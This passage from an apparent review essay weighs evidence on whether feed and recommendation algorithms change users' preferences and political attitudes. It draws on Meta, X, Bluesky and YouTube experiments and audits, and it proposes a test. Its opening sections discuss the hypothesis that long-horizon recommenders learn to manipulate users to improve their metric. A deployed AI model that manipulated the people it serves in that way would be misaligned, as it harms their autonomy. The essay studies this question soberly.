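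Some evidence suggests that real users change, but it doesn't explain why. HackerNoon's *Ensuring Ethical AI* reproduces the conclusion of a study of more than 50,000 Amazon users, which found that changing one's preferences on the site had become harder over time. According to the study, its sampling method makes it difficult to generalize to all customers. The trend may also have causes other than the algorithm, since many other things change on a shopping site over the years. In a LessWrong discussion, *What's the actual evidence that AI marketing tools are…*, someone with experience of product search wrote that customers measurably adapt to such systems while the systems adapt to them. That is plausible, but a customer may learn which search terms work and still want the same things as before.

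Evidence from YouTube goes against the idea that a recommender learns to change its users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi 2024) found that recommendations, if anything, moderated what people watched. Bots have no preferences to change, so the study shows which videos the system leads to but not how it affects viewers' preferences. Still, a system that benefited from making people extreme should recommend extreme videos at least some of the time. Experiments on X have found changes in political attitudes, but, as in the worked example, a myopic feed could cause the same changes.

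The strong form therefore remains a hypothesis about live recommenders. Long-horizon systems exist, and simulations show that they would manipulate users under certain assumptions, but no one appears to have shown that a live system changed people because doing so improved the metric it was optimizing.

### A test that would decide

A platform could test the strong form by randomly assigning users to three rankers for several months. One would be myopic and two would have long horizons, but the training for one of the long-horizon rankers would give it no credit for changing people's preferences. All three would use the same kind of model, the same user information and the same pool of posts, and the platform would not update any of them during the experiment. The Netflix experiment by Aridor and colleagues shows that freezing a recommender this way is practical.

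The third ranker would be the hardest to build. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it would use the policy that training would produce if recommendations did not affect preferences, and nobody can collect data from such a world. A company could approximate it by fitting a model of its users, as Carroll and colleagues propose, and training both long-horizon rankers on simulated users. The simulated users' preferences would respond to one ranker's recommendations but follow a path fixed in advance for the other. Any difference between the two policies would then come from the opportunity to change people, and the live experiment would show whether that difference changed real users too.

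The platform would also need to measure preferences independently of the feeds. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests comparing what people choose in a fixed decision context after they have spent time under different policies. Every few weeks, the platform could show users in all three groups the same posts in random order. Because none of the rankers would select these posts, a recommender with better information about its users could not affect the results. Some of the posts should come from sources new to everyone, so that a user who had merely discovered a good channel would not appear to have changed their tastes.

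If the strong form is true, the ordinary long-horizon ranker will give up some immediate clicks to show posts that change people, and its users will change more than those in the third group. If the two long-horizon rankers show similar posts and their users change equally, the change is a side effect. If users of the myopic ranker change just as much, planning ahead does not add to the change. In Russell's version, the changed users will also be easier to predict and will have moved towards political extremes. A feed that changed users' hobbies but not their politics would confirm the strong form but not his account of politics.

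This experiment would not cover the route that Krueger and colleagues identified, in which a company's choice among versions of a recommender rewards changes to users that no ranker plans. To test for that, a platform could give one group the versions that won their A/B tests and another group versions picked at random from the same candidates. If the winning versions changed users more than the random ones did, and the extra change accounted for some of their success, the selection process would be rewarding changes to users. Both experiments could use the same measure of preferences.

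A large platform has far more users than this experiment needs, since detecting an effect of 0.02 SD takes about 39,000 people per group. Consent would be harder, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that such experiments on real people raise ethical questions. However, the long-horizon ranker would resemble ones that platforms already run without measuring their effect on preferences.

Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's ranker, but they could use volunteers' click histories to test Russell's assumption that people with more extreme views are more predictable. They would follow the same people over time and check whether a model predicted their clicks better after their views became more extreme. The comparison group would be people who clicked just as often but whose views hadn't changed.

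## Polarization and political opinion in field experiments

The weak form of the third premise claims only that a feed can change its users' politics without having learned to do so. Since 2020, several teams have tested this by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users and then asking them about politics. At first, the results seem to conflict. Experiments with Meta found no effect on political attitudes. An independent experiment on X found that the algorithm moved opinions to the right but did not change affective polarization. Two other experiments re-ranked posts by content and slightly changed affective polarization.

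### The 2020 election studies

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run experiments on its users with a team of outside academics. The academics took no payment, registered their analysis plans before they had the data, and had the final say on what they published. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes Michael Wagner, a professor whose job was to evaluate the collaboration. He called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

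Three of the experiments changed users' feeds for three months, from late September to late December 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed. According to Iyer, these users spent much less time on both platforms and more on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet users with the chronological feed were no less polarized than the others in their feelings about the parties or their views on issues. They also knew about as much about the election and were about as likely to vote.

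This result counts against the view that bringing back the chronological feed would calm politics. It is less informative about engagement ranking itself, because the change removed some kinds of bad content but added others, and the two effects may have offset each other. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concludes that chronological feeds may not improve social media, which leaves open whether a better ranking would.

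The same team also tested the reshare button, which critics often blame for spreading outrage. In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users, the team removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset. Princeton University (2023) reports that these users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less partisan news. Their polarization did not change. There was some evidence that they knew less about the news, so people had apparently been learning about it from reshared posts.

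The remaining experiment addressed the "echo chamber" idea that feeds polarize people by surrounding them with content from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of what people saw came from like-minded sources. The median American adult on Facebook got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

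The team then recruited 23,377 users and, for a random half, moved like-minded sources as far down the feed as it could without leaving some people with almost nothing to read. Like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what people saw to 36.2%. On a typical day, that meant 92 like-minded posts out of 255 instead of 143 out of 267. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources from the other side did. People engaged with the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate.

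None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that favoured the user's party, changed detectably. The team also looked at subgroups, such as people with strong views or little digital experience, and none of its 272 estimates was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a similar result for paid content. In an experiment with more than 60,000 users, removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

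### What the null results rule out

The Meta studies were large enough for their null results to be informative. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out that showing people fewer like-minded sources had an effect of 0.12 SD or more on any of their eight measures within three months. Seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03 SD.

It's much harder to say what these results mean for the long rise in American polarization. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares the Meta estimates for affective polarization, all below 0.03 SD, with a national rise of 1.1 SD. It concludes that the experiments were not big enough to test whether social media contributed substantially, though it says there are other reasons to doubt that it did. A null result from a three-month experiment is compatible with either a large or a negligible long-term effect. If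 a feed added 0.03 SD every three months and none of it faded, ten years would add 1.2 SD, more than the entire rise. If the effect levelled off after the first few months, it would stay at 0.03 SD and hardly matter.

The participants had also been using Facebook for years. The feed may already have affected them, and three months of a different feed might not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this, although they found no sign that the effect of changing the feed differed between newer and long-time users. They also point out that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced exposure to like-minded sources. Increasing it might have had a larger effect.

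Another of their explanations is that there was little political content to remove. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Uncivil posts made up 3.15% of views in the control group and 2.81% in the treated group, a reduction of about one post a day. The experiment therefore tests the echo-chamber theory well but barely tests the theory that hostile posts make people hostile.

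### Facebook's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, later questioned whether the experiment's comparison group had seen the ordinary Facebook feed. They pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The paper by Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which gave the comparison group an unusual feed for part of the study.

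Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links and found that the untrustworthy share of those views fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency measures could account for a considerable part of the difference between the feeds, and that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

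Guess and colleagues partly addressed this in the original paper by acknowledging that the results might have been different with another ranking system in place of the status quo. But readers could not learn from this general caution that the status quo changed in the middle of the experiment.

The objection weakens the finding on misinformation but doesn't overturn it. If the emergency measures caused the full 24% fall and had the same effect throughout the study, the algorithmic feed without them would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). The correction could be smaller, since the fall began nearly six weeks into the study, or larger, since a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

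If the emergency measures made Facebook's feed milder than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate any harm the usual feed does to political attitudes. That is some reason to discount the null result, but it isn't evidence of harm. The objection is weaker against the like-minded and reshare experiments, because both groups kept the algorithmic feed and so both received the emergency measures.

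Deactivation experiments compare people who leave a platform with people who stay, so they need no comparison feed. In the largest of these, also part of the 2020 project, a team led by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and had a random subset deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on affective polarization were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump, but the effect did not reach the significance threshold the team had set in advance. A 2018 experiment had found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. The 2020 result makes it unlikely that Facebook's ranking was generating much hostility from week to week that autumn, since people who left escaped the ranking too. However, they also lost anything on the platform that made them less hostile, which could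 have offset the effect of escaping the ranking.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Everyone in the Meta experiments started with the algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the opposite change, from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, because X lets people choose between the two and about a quarter of their participants were using the chronological feed. Working without X's cooperation, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey, and 85% said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

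This gave the team two experiments, one among people who started on the chronological feed and one among people who started on the algorithmic feed. Each compared those who switched to the other feed with those who kept their original feed.

| Outcome, in SD | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
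| Seeing investigations of Trump as unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of turning it off are. In percentage terms, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, though the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. A study that measured only affective polarization would not have detected these changes in opinion.

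The switch-on result comes from 1,206 people, 580 of whom switched. They had chosen the chronological feed, which is not the default, and were somewhat older, more educated and heavier users of X than the rest. The null result for switching off comes from 3,759 people and is not due to a small sample. The published figures imply a range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 SD for the combined opinion measure, so switching off could have moved people at most very slightly to the left. The difference between the two experiments is also probably too large to be due to chance.

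### Why switching off may not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Their browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts (by 2.9 percentage points) and posts from political activists (5.9 points), and a much smaller share of posts from news organizations (15.5 points). The share of liberal posts was only 1 point larger.

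People who switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative activists, who would remain in their feeds even with the algorithm off. In the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm during the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts people followed. If the Meta participants had followed accounts suggested by Facebook in earlier years, the same mechanism would help explain why a chronological feed didn't change their attitudes.

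The evidence for this explanation is weaker than that for the change in opinion. The team had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the 1,206 people. Of these, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of the others, a difference of about ten people. The explanation also depends on a sequence that nobody has observed in full. The people whose opinions changed were still using the algorithm when they took the final survey. The idea that they would have kept their new opinions after switching it off is an inference from a different group, who had used the algorithm all along. A third group that switched the algorithm on for a few weeks and then off again would have tested this directly.

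People who seek out a chronological feed may also simply respond differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues re-weighted the two samples to match in age, education and other traits, and the asymmetry remained. But they say they cannot rule out differences they did not measure, such as a desire for control.

The experiment supports the weak form of the third premise better than any of the Meta studies, since a commercial feed changed political opinions within two months. It is less clear whether narrow optimization caused this. X's owner, Elon Musk, has strong political views, and Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. A ranker that maximizes engagement could favour conservative activists because their posts get more clicks and replies, but a company could also promote them deliberately. The paper cites an earlier study that found Twitter's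 algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company, so engagement is a plausible cause, though not an established one.

### A feed that researchers built themselves

Researchers can remove the platform owner's preferences from an experiment by building the ranker themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, as the feeds of X and Meta do, the second was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of people who post constantly, made toxic posts less likely to appear and favoured constructive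 ones.

The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see people in their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups.

In this case the engagement target, or at least the team's version of it, did cause the change in content, because nobody at the company was adjusting the feed for other reasons. The psychological result is more modest, since thinking that others are hostile is not the same as becoming hostile. It also may not carry over to platforms with a more even political mix, because Bluesky's users lean left. After the election, people with the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did,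 which is relevant to the supposed conflict between engagement and what users value.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

The re-ranking experiments targeted the posts that researchers suspected of causing harm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) focused on posts that express hostility to political opponents or disregard for democracy. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

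The team recruited partisan X users in the summer of 2024 and accepted only those whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension re-ordered the "For You" feed as it loaded. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people. For others, it added more hostile posts, always from the participant's own side. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The changes lasted seven days, and 1,256 people completed the study.

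Feelings toward the other party became 2.11 degrees warmer on the 100-degree thermometer (95% range 0.15 to 4.06) in the group that saw fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79) in the group that saw more. The uncertainty is large, but the two effects came from separate samples and went in the expected directions. Surveys placed in the feed showed similar shifts, along with about five points less anger on a 100-point scale when hostile posts were reduced and five points more when they were added. The effects on emotion were gone by the final survey. Three-quarters of participants said they noticed no impact on their experience, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

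Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of the national trend in polarization. The comparison conveys their size, but it can wrongly suggest that a week of altered posts reversed three years of polarization. The final survey came one day after the changes ended, so the experiment cannot show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

The two treatments also had effects of about the same size, even though the first removed 91% of hostile posts and the second added only 23%. Adding a few hostile posts may do as much harm as removing many does good, which would fit the asymmetry that Nyhan and colleagues suspected. The ranges are so wide that the similarity may also be due to chance.

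This experiment shows that the content of a feed affects how people feel about their opponents, but not that optimizing for engagement produces that content. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A ranker that maximizes engagement might therefore increase hostility by showing more political posts of every kind, without ranking the hostile ones higher.

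### Six months on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects last and whether they appear on other platforms. They used five alternative rankings, three from a competition they held and two of their own. A browser extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from around September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each of whom saw either one of the five rankings or the platforms' own.

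Two of the rankings re-ordered existing posts. One favoured posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also moved insults and outrage down. The three competition entries added new posts. One added content that defied political stereotypes, another added content that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and the third added news from 95 reliable outlets of varied leanings.

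Averaged over the five rankings, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt warmer toward their opponents and partly because they felt cooler toward their own side. All five estimates were reductions, but only two were significant on their own, those for adding news (0.044 SD) and for promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD). Trust in other people rose slightly. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side, well-being and knowledge of the news did not change, even though one ranking had been designed to improve news knowledge.

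The paper's subtitle describes reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which is a generous reading of the results. People spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. These changes are small, but the increase on X suggests that X's own ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly with the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. In the Bluesky experiment, by contrast, people enjoyed a less toxic feed more, so making a feed less divisive can lead people to like it more or less.

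The polarization result needs some caution. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. There was no sign that dropout differed between rankings, which supports comparing them, but the people who stayed may not be typical. The effect, 0.027 SD, is also tiny for a sample of this size. By the rule given earlier, detecting it takes more than 20,000 people per group. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number considerably because it removes stable differences between them, but the result only just reaches significance and could easily shrink in a repeat.

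### Which differences can be explained

The findings disagree less once the effects are on a common scale. The Meta estimates were mostly within 0.03 SD of zero, and the effect in Stray and colleagues is 0.027 SD. These numbers are compatible, even though one team reports no detectable effect and the other a significant reduction. The later work adds evidence that the effect of a better ranking is probably not exactly zero.

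The amount of hostile content each experiment removed explains more of the difference in results. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, and the treatment removed about 15 of those. In the like-minded experiment, an average Facebook user in the control group saw about eight uncivil posts a day. Demoting like-minded sources removed one of them, and a feed that halved incivility would have removed about four. The counts are only roughly comparable because the classifiers differ, but the Facebook experiments clearly removed much less of the content that might matter.

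The same reasoning may explain why turning off X's algorithm did not reduce affective polarization. Milli and colleagues found that 46% of political tweets in the algorithmic feed were hostile, compared with 38% in the chronological one, so the switch would remove about 17% of the hostility. If removing 91% warms people by 2.11 degrees, removing 17% should warm them by about 0.4 degrees, which Gauthier and colleagues had little chance of detecting. This estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the number of posts removed. The half of the experiment that added hostile posts implies around two degrees, but an effect that large should have shown up among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed.

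If the smaller estimate is right, engagement ranking can be responsible for only part of the effect of hostile posts. These posts do affect people, but most of the ones people see on X would also reach them under a chronological ranking, because they follow the people who write them. The algorithm may have caused some of those follows, as Gauthier and colleagues argue, but most of the hostility in a feed could still come from the people users follow rather than from the ranking.

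Differences between the platforms remain unexplained. Nobody has repeated the switch-on experiment on Facebook. Doing so might show whether the Meta studies missed an effect by testing only long-standing users of the algorithm, or whether X is a special case. Experiments on YouTube have found that its recommendations have little polarizing effect, which slightly favours the idea that X is a special case. All the experiments described here took place in the United States, mostly around presidential elections, when people's feelings about the parties may be unusually hard to change. In every experiment, most of each participant's friends and favourite creators kept the old feed, so any effect that depends on everyone changing together would not appear.

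The lack of growth in the effect over time is the hardest result to account for. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi and colleagues measured only the change in warmth toward opponents. The 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. Part of it came from cooler feelings toward their own side, so the change in warmth toward opponents must have been smaller than 1.5 degrees. Six months of altered feeds therefore appear to have changed warmth toward opponents less than one week did.

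Dilution may explain some of this. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, whereas Piccardi and colleagues told their participants to use X only in a web browser. Most of the five rankings also added good posts instead of removing hostile ones. But if a feed's effects built up month after month, six months should have made up for much of the dilution, and there is no sign that they did. This counts against the calculation in which 0.03 SD every three months becomes 1.2 SD in a decade. It is not conclusive, because feelings about parties may adapt to a new feed within weeks while opinions and the accounts a person follows keep changing, and no experiment has yet tracked either for more than a few months.

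## Radicalization and the YouTube rabbit hole

The experiments on Facebook and X looked for small changes in the attitudes of many users. Critics of YouTube make the more alarming claim that its recommendations turn some ordinary viewers into extremists. Medium's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* attributes the theory to the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and says that Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, later corroborated it. According to the theory, YouTube keeps people watching by nudging them towards more and more extreme videos. This may be harmless with most subjects, but with politics it can lead viewers to conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda.

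The rabbit-hole claim is that recommendations lead ordinary viewers, step by step, to extremist content they would not have sought. People often defend it with evidence for weaker claims. One is that a viewer can reach extremist videos by following recommendations, but a persistent viewer can reach almost anything on a site where every page suggests other videos. Another is that YouTube serves extremist videos to people who already want them, which any system that predicts viewing would do.

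Good evidence supports both weaker claims. O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues (2013), in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble*, found that someone who opened an extreme-right video was highly likely to get recommendations for more. A later survey of the research, *Systematic review*, concludes that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". Neither finding shows that the viewer started with ordinary videos, or would have kept to them without the recommendations.

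### Audits with artificial viewers

In an audit, researchers record what the site recommends to a simulated viewer. The best-known one, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), also followed real commenters. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues sorted political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects; the "alt-lite", which flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies embracing them; and the openly extreme "alt-right". Using 72 million comments, they tracked people who had at first commented only on the two milder groups. Of the people who fit that description in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12% had gone on to comment on alt-right videos. Roughly 40% of all alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on the milder groups, while no more than 6% had come from mainstream media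 channels.

The 12% figure excludes everyone the team could no longer track. Of the 1.25 million people in the full 2017 group, a little over 60,000 moved, or about 5%. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, object that very few viewers comment and that a comment may be hostile. Ribeiro and colleagues had partly answered the point about hostility by reading 900 comments, of which only five criticized the video. A more basic problem is that the comments don't show why people moved. Someone whose interest in the far right was growing for other reasons would comment in the same pattern even on a site with no recommender.

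The team examined the recommender separately, collecting more than two million recommendations without logging in and simulating a viewer who clicked at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this viewer reached an alt-right channel within five steps about once in 25 attempts by following suggested channels, but only about once in 2,000 by following suggested videos. Neither kind of recommendation led directly to the alt-right from mainstream media channels, where an ordinary viewer might start.

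Ledwich and Zaitsev recorded the recommendations attached to videos from about 800 political channels and concluded that YouTube's algorithm steers viewers away from extremist content and towards mainstream news. But their simulated viewer had no viewing history. They defended this by saying that YouTube was unlikely to use vastly different criteria for logged-in users. McCann replies in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the results describe only newcomers. This is a serious limitation because the rabbit-hole claim is about recommendations that respond to what each person has watched.

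In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated browsers to simulate viewers with a watch history. Each browser watched 100 videos of one political leaning, for 30 seconds each, and then followed the "up next" suggestions through 20 videos. The researchers scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) by looking at who shared them on Twitter and which partisan figures those people followed.

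YouTube's recommendations did respond to a browser's viewing history. The first video on the homepage of a very right-wing browser was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time. But as browsers followed further recommendations, the like-minded videos hardly became more extreme. Their average score moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing browsers and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones, and more moderate browsers showed no such progression. Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues had written in an earlier version of the audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". By publication, they no longer reported a meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

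They did find more recommendations from conspiratorial, radical or otherwise "problematic" channels further along the trail. These never exceeded 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of the browsers encountered at least one. A low rate can still reach many browsers, because a 2.5% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 40% chance of at least one encounter. The list of problematic channels is broad, and includes socialists and religious conservatives as well as white identitarians and QAnon followers.

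A browser that has watched only 30-second clips of one side's politics doesn't represent a real user well. Researchers at New York University instead asked participants to log in to their own accounts and follow recommendations by a fixed rule for more than 20 steps. According to The Markup, they found that the algorithm did not lead most users into extremist rabbit holes, though it did push them into a narrower ideological range. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content*, which also took personalization into account, compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab and reported that YouTube did promote extreme content. None of these audits can establish what the same person would have watched without the recommendations.

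### Who watches extremist channels

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans to measure what people watched from 2016 to 2019. In an average month, people whose news viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of the panel. Far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30% over the four years. The share of "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposition to progressive ideas about identity and race, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

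The records don't include the recommendations people saw, but they do show which page each person visited just before a video.

| Page visited just before | Mainstream left | Centre | Anti-woke | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 40.1% | 32.0% | 38.6% | 35.8% |
| YouTube homepage | 10.7% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 7.9% |
| Search | 10.5% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Another website | 33.7% | 40.2% | 35.5% | 41.3% |

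If every view reached from the homepage or another video came from a recommendation, the recommender would account for about 44% of far-right views and 51% of mainstream left ones. These shares are approximate because people keep several tabs open, but they don't suggest that far-right videos depend unusually heavily on recommendations. Viewers of far-right videos were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites.

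Hosseinmardi and colleagues also reasoned that if recommendations pull people towards extremism, far-right videos should be more common late in a viewing session and in longer sessions. The videos were no more common late in a session, and they were less common in longer sessions. This counts against radicalization within a single session. It's weaker evidence against radicalization over months, because each visit might be short, and 80% of the sessions in the study consisted of a single video.

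Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, also recorded YouTube's recommendations. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved each YouTube page they opened. The team distinguished extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, from "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. They then counted rabbit-hole events, adding one condition at a time to the definition.

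| The participant... | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| and moved to a more extreme type of channel by doing so | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| and did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| and did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants, or about a dozen people in a sample of this size, had an event that ended at an extremist channel. The definition is broad in that a single click counts, without a step-by-step descent, and the alternative category even includes Joe Rogan's podcast, which accounted for 22% of viewing time in that category. But it excludes everything people watch on a type of channel after they subscribe to one, even if a recommendation led them to subscribe. The extension also missed viewing on phones, and Chen and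 colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound.

Most views of extremist channels came from a small, committed audience. Only 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on these channels, and people who already subscribed to at least one of them accounted for 85% of the views. On the pages of extremist videos, 41% of YouTube's recommendations were for other extremist videos, but people watching mainstream news or non-political videos very rarely saw such recommendations.

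Viewers of these channels had also tended to score high on hostile sexism in a survey two years earlier. This suggests that they brought their attitudes with them, but Chen and colleagues point out that YouTube may have helped to form those attitudes before the survey. Even if it did not, the site gives extremists a place to gather and a way to make money. That harm comes more from hosting and subscriptions than from ranking, so it is weak evidence about narrow optimizers.

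### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi and a partly new team used what they call counterfactual bots to compare what real people watched with what they would have watched by only following recommendations, a comparison that neither audits nor browsing records allow. They took the viewing histories of 125 people, 32 centrists and 93 with far-right tastes, and split each history into two runs of 60 videos. For each person, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. The other three instead clicked on recommendations, one choosing the top "up next" suggestion, another a random suggestion from the sidebar, and the third a random one from the homepage.

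The team gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel and calculated

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the recommendation-following bot watched

The result was positive for all three kinds of bot, meaning that people chose more partisan videos than the algorithm led to. For the up-next bot, the team estimated the gap at 0.029 before taking the person's history into account, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 adds about 0.003, so thirty would add 0.09. The heaviest far-right viewers therefore differed most from their bots. For centrists, the gap was small and the recommendations were largely non-partisan.

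Ribeiro, who had led the study of commenters, was a co-author. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Ribeiro's conclusion that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they do now. His two studies are compatible, because people can move towards the far right even while the recommendations steer them away from it.

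The bots also measured how quickly YouTube stops recommending far-right videos after a user stops watching them. Once an account began watching videos from a centrist's viewing history, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage changed more slowly for accounts with a longer far-right history.

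The method counts more than the person's own wishes as preference, because the real viewer was also choosing from YouTube's recommendations and may have picked the most extreme video on each page. A bot that clicks on the top suggestion, or a random one, will not follow that path. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm alone does not lead people to extremes, but it does not test what happens when someone with a slight leaning keeps choosing the most extreme video offered. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the real viewer brought to the second 60 videos. The experiment had practical limits too, since the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days and copied only desktop users.

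### Changing the recommendations

Only experiments on people can show whether recommendations change what viewers believe. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 8,883 participants in all, on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube and filled with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

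In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey and returned a week later to watch videos. Each began with an assigned video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the other. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole more directly by assigning people sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

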